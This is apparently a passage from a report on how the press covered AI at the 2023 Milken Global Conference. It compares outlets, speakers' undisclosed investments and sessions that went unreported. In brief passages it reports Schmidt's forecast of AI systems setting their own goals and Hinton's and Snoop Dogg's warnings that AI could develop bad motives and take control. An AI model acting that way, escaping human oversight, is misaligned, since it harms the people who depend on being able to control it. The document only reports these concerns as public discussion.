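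This is a striking gap, given the news of Hinton's resignation that week. Someone may have raised the subject in private, or in the large parts of the public sessions that reporters didn't quote. By the end of May, Altman and the heads of two other AI companies had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Milken Institute reassured its readers that most people working in AI did not seem to share this fear, but in the survey it cited, a large minority of researchers (36%) at least weakly agreed that advanced AI could lead to a nuclear-level catastrophe.

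Schmidt had discussed loss of control at the 2022 Global Conference, six months before ChatGPT's release. An undated transcript, Swyx Mixtape's *[Misc] Eric Schmidt on AI*, introduces him as a guest at the event. In it he gives a twenty-year forecast and adds that this "technically means May 2042", which dates his remarks to May 2022. The Milken Institute's programme lists him on stage on 2 May that year.

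He said AI systems could not yet set their own objectives, because people chose their problems. He expected this to change in about twenty years, which he gave as the median prediction. A human opponent has familiar limits, such as needing sleep and fearing death. With a machine "doing its own thing", he said, nobody would know what it could do or where it would stop, and "we don't even have a language to discuss how we would regulate these things".

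Schmidt expected only a handful of such systems to exist, because of the computing power they would need. He thought countries would keep them behind fences and armed guards, like the plutonium store he had visited as part of his military work. He was describing machines decades away, so he could prefer lighter treatment for the chatbots of 2023 without contradicting himself. But he never explained at what point guarded facilities should replace an agreement among companies. By September 2023, when he and Elon Musk raised existential risk at the Senate forum, he seemed to think the question was more urgent.

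## What did the press report, and what did it leave out?

Financial reporters went to Beverly Hills expecting a gloomy week about banks. On 29 April, the day before the conference opened, Fortune ran a Bloomberg preview with "bank failures, broken markets" in its headline. It described First Republic Bank as close to collapse, property defaults as rising, and dealmaking, which many attendees depend on for their living, as in a slump. The hopeful topics were medical research, longevity and mindfulness. The article did not mention AI, and its closest reference was to Michael Milken's "techno-optimism".

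First Republic then failed on Monday before the first panels began. It was the second-largest bank failure in American history. The same day, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen warned that the government could run out of cash by 1 June unless Congress raised the debt limit.

The day's reports focused on finance. Axios ran *Milken kicks off spotlighting banking system, commercial real estate* (2023). Basak's Bloomberg newsletter, *Live from the Milken conference, Day 1* (2023), led with Marc Rowan, the head of the investment firm Apollo, who wondered what business regional banks would have left. Reuters collected comments from five money managers (Mandl and Herbst-Bayliss, in *Quotes*), who talked about interest rates, risk and companies that would struggle to refinance their debts, but not about AI. Tuesday's coverage was similar, judging by American Banker's *Wells Fargo's Scharf says regulators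 acted correctly on banks*, a round-up of Bloomberg's reporting on bank failures, bad credit and the debt ceiling.

POLITICO's special conference newsletter is the most telling example because it covered politics as well as finance. *Wall Street bets on Globalization 2.0* (Warmbrodt, 2023), published on Tuesday, discussed trade, Ukraine, China, climate spending and Donald Trump's chances of re-election. Its list of the day's sessions to watch included the chess champion Garry Kasparov and two state governors, but left out "Governing AI" and "Tech Titans", both held that day. The newsletter mentioned AI only in an advertisement for one of POLITICO's own events.

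This probably reflects who was reporting as much as what people were discussing. Warmbrodt was POLITICO's financial services editor, Basak was a finance correspondent, and a bank had just failed. On Friday, Business Insider's newsletter (DeFrancesco, in *Davos vs. Milken*) called the conference "unabashedly about finance". It also recommended ways to learn ChatGPT, but in a separate item unrelated to the conference. CNBC broadcast live from the conference and may have covered AI more than the written reports did.

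By 2026, financial reporting on the conference covered AI. Reuters (2026) gathered quotes from investors at that year's event and listed the economic impact of AI among the topics they had come to discuss. Axios' *CEOs at Milken* (2026) reported that "AI optimism was everywhere". A consultant told Axios that there had been much more talk of an AI bubble the year before.

### What each outlet chose

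The outlets that covered AI at the 2023 conference mostly focused on one speaker each. General and business news outlets focused on Ashton Kutcher, Fox Business on Eric Schmidt, and the government technology press on Arati Prabhakar.

| Outlet | Speaker | Where the words came from | Speaker's investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Kutcher | The stage, plus a written statement | Gives the size of his AI fund and two holdings |
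| Entrepreneur (Silverman) | Kutcher | Business Insider, plus the same statement | Gives the size of the fund and three holdings |
| Benzinga | Kutcher | The stage, partly through Business Insider | Says he is investing heavily in AI |
| Fox Business | Schmidt | A Yahoo Finance interview at the conference | None given |
| MeriTalk | Prabhakar | The stage | Not applicable |
| Worth (2023) | Kutcher and Prabhakar | Both had said it on stage | Calls Kutcher an "investor", without mentioning the fund |

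Only some of this was independent reporting. Entrepreneur and Benzinga both relied on Business Insider for Kutcher's warning to companies, so much of the coverage of the conference's most repeated line about AI came from one reporter's notes on one panel. A reader who saw the warning in three outlets could easily have taken it for the general view at the conference.

The outlets did reasonably well at telling readers that Kutcher had money in AI. But they treated the fund as a sign of his conviction, and none pointed out that his advice would help the companies he had invested in. Fox News promised to reveal "why he's betting on Artificial Intelligence". Fox News and Entrepreneur also repeated Kutcher's publicity for the fund, quoting a statement in which he called AI potentially the most significant technology since the internet.

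Fox Business introduced Schmidt through his public service and his book on AI with Henry Kissinger, but left out his investments. CNBC had reported in October 2022 that he was investing in AI start-ups while he chaired the government's AI commission. Those investments were relevant because he would soon argue that AI companies should write their own rules.

None of these articles quotes anyone who disagreed with the speaker. None reports anyone asking Kutcher for an example of a company that had failed because it was slow to adopt AI, or asking Prabhakar when her principles would become binding. The moderator, Julia Boorstin of CNBC, may have pressed them on stage, but the articles don't include her questions. Fox Business did print Schmidt's own doubts about hype and errors, so its readers got a more balanced picture of the technology than Kutcher's audience did.

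Worth, a magazine about wealth, published the broadest summary. It ranked AI third, after the economy and energy and ahead of health, and wrote, "Virtually everyone agreed on one point: AI is changing everything." It supported this with one quotation each from Kutcher and Prabhakar. Both thought AI was important, but the statement is too vague to show how their advice differed. Kutcher was telling companies to hurry, while Prabhakar was telling the country to manage the risks first.

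Worth's version of Prabhakar's words also differs from MeriTalk's. MeriTalk quotes her remarks about managing the transition and managing risks separately, and the second quotation begins with what the government was doing. Worth joined the two with an ellipsis and left out the part about the government. MeriTalk's wording is clumsier and more repetitive, as speech tends to be, so it is probably closer to what she said. Worth kept the meaning but made an official describing her administration's policy sound like someone giving general advice.

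### Snoop Dogg and the writers' strike

The AI remark from the conference that spread most widely came from a session on hip-hop. The rapper Snoop Dogg appeared for half an hour on Wednesday afternoon with Larry Jackson, a former Apple Music executive who ran the music company Gamma. Shirley Halperin, the executive editor of Variety, moderated. The listing, Milken Institute's *A Conversation with Snoop Dogg and Larry Jackson* (2023), described a celebration of fifty years of hip-hop and the story of Snoop Dogg's success in business, but did not mention AI.

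Hollywood's writers had gone on strike the day before, 2 May. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, wanted better pay from streaming services and a rule against using AI to write or rewrite scripts. The studios had responded to the AI demand by offering annual meetings about technology. Ars Technica (2023) reported that Halperin asked Snoop Dogg about AI in connection with the strike, and printed Snoop Dogg's answer at length.

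Instead of discussing scripts, he said someone had made him an AI that could talk to him. He was amazed that it could "hold a real conversation", because he had seen such things in films as a child. He had also heard that "the old dude that created AI" thought it wasn't safe, because the AIs had minds of their own and were going to start doing what they liked. He asked whether he was in a film right now, and whether he needed to invest in AI so that he could have one with him. "I'm lost, I don't know," he finished, and the audience laughed.

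The "old dude" Snoop Dogg mentioned was Geoffrey Hinton, whose departure from Google had been in the news for two days. The rapper's summary was rough but fair. Later that month Hinton told NPR that machines smarter than people "might get bad motives and take control". Snoop Dogg's remark, which he made when asked about a labour dispute, was the conference's best-known comment on losing control of AI.

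Snoop Dogg was much surer of himself on pay. When Jackson called it "an exciting time" for hip-hop because streaming had opened up distribution, Snoop Dogg replied that he didn't understand how anyone got paid from streaming (The Fader's *Snoop Dogg blasts streaming royalty model, expresses support for writer's strike* (2023)). He asked how an artist could "get a billion streams and not get a million dollars".

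The sums are possible. At a commonly quoted rate of $3 to $5 per thousand streams, a billion streams bring in $3 million to $5 million, but that money goes first to the rights holders. An artist on a 20% royalty would get $600,000 to $1 million, before repaying any advance from the record company. TheWrap's *Snoop Dogg Backs Striking Writers, Blasts Studio Accounting* (2023) reported that Snoop Dogg supported the striking writers, whose complaint about streaming was similar, and asked whoever ran the industry, if they were in the room, to help "track this money down".

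The press turned this into two stories. Music and entertainment outlets mostly ran the one about pay. Stereogum's *Snoop Dogg Speaks Out In Support Of Writers Strike* described the Milken Institute as "not exactly known to be sympathetic to workers' concerns". Pringle (2023), in *Snoop Dogg goes off script in interview with former Apple Music director*, covered the pay remarks for Fortune. Worth mentioned only the pay remarks and a "gin and juice" toast. The clip circulated again in July, after film and television actors joined the writers on strike and someone posted it on Twitter. ABC7's *'Where's the money'* (2023) then mistakenly placed the event in Santa Monica, where the institute has its headquarters.

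The AI story spread largely because Hinton liked it. He sent the video to a reporter at Wired and told him, "Snoop gets it" (Wired, *What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer*, 2023). Fortune (2023) repeated the line the same day. On 27 May, NPR opened an interview with Hinton by playing the clip, and he said it had made him laugh (Allyn, *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, 2023). The New Yorker was still quoting it in March 2024, in an article about people who fear AI. They agree that it was among the most "refreshingly candid" reactions to ChatGPT, according to the passage reproduced in NextDraft's *Wag the Dogg*.

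They had a point, since Snoop Dogg was one of the few speakers that week to admit that he didn't understand AI. But we can learn little about the conference from the clip. HotNewHipHop's *Snoop Dogg's Mind Blown After Conversation With A.I. Model* (2023) reported that AI and similar topics "took center stage" there, which seems to exaggerate AI's place at a conference where banking was also a major concern.

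### The sessions that went unreported

No news report of the "Governing AI" session has turned up, though the institute streamed its public sessions and reporters could have covered it remotely. This is the most damaging gap in the coverage because Kai-Fu Lee's call for regulation appeared only in the institute's own later account. People who relied on the news would have learned that Kutcher and Elad Gil warned about regulation, but not that Lee, an AI investor, wanted it.

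Coverage of "Tech Titans" was only slightly better, relying on Schmidt's Yahoo Finance interview instead of reporting on the session itself. Sideline interviews suit the broadcaster, which gets its own footage, and the guest, who doesn't have to share the time or answer another speaker, but they are a poor record of a debate. The coverage doesn't show whether Reid Hoffman disagreed with Schmidt about guardrails on Tuesday.

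The closed sessions received even less coverage. Two journalists, Connie Loizos of TechCrunch and Gillian Tett of the Financial Times, were among the moderators of one of them, "What Matters Now", where OpenAI's Brad Lightcap was a guest. The programme doesn't label that session off the record, but no account of what Lightcap said seems to have been published.

### Partners and moderators

News organisations helped to put on the conference as well as reporting on it. The institute expected more than 150 journalists on site and another 75 or so online. Journalists also moderated sessions throughout the programme. Boorstin of CNBC, Gadi Schwartz of NBC News and Stephanie Ruhle of MSNBC moderated all the main public sessions on AI and technology between them. All three channels then belonged to NBCUniversal. Bloomberg supplied several moderators for the finance panels, and the head of its media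 business, Scott Havens, spoke on the panel about digital transformation.

Very few reporters checked what speakers said about AI or called a critic. That was the reporters' job, because a moderator can ask a hard question but can't easily do either before the session ends. The moderating wasn't to blame for this, since the outlets that repeated Kutcher's warning most freely, such as Entrepreneur and Benzinga, did not run the AI panels.

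POLITICO had the closest formal tie to the institute. According to the Milken Institute's *Global Conference 2023* (2023) page, POLITICO "joined the Milken Institute to bring to life" the event in its newsletter, but that phrase doesn't specify who paid for what or who chose the stories. Warmbrodt's Tuesday edition reported a NATO admiral's interview with POLITICO's own editor-in-chief, though the admiral's criticism of financiers over weapons production would have been news with any moderator. The edition did little to promote the institute's AI sessions.

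In its 2024 report, Worth described itself as a media partner of the conference, but there is no evidence that it was already one when it wrote that virtually everyone agreed about AI.
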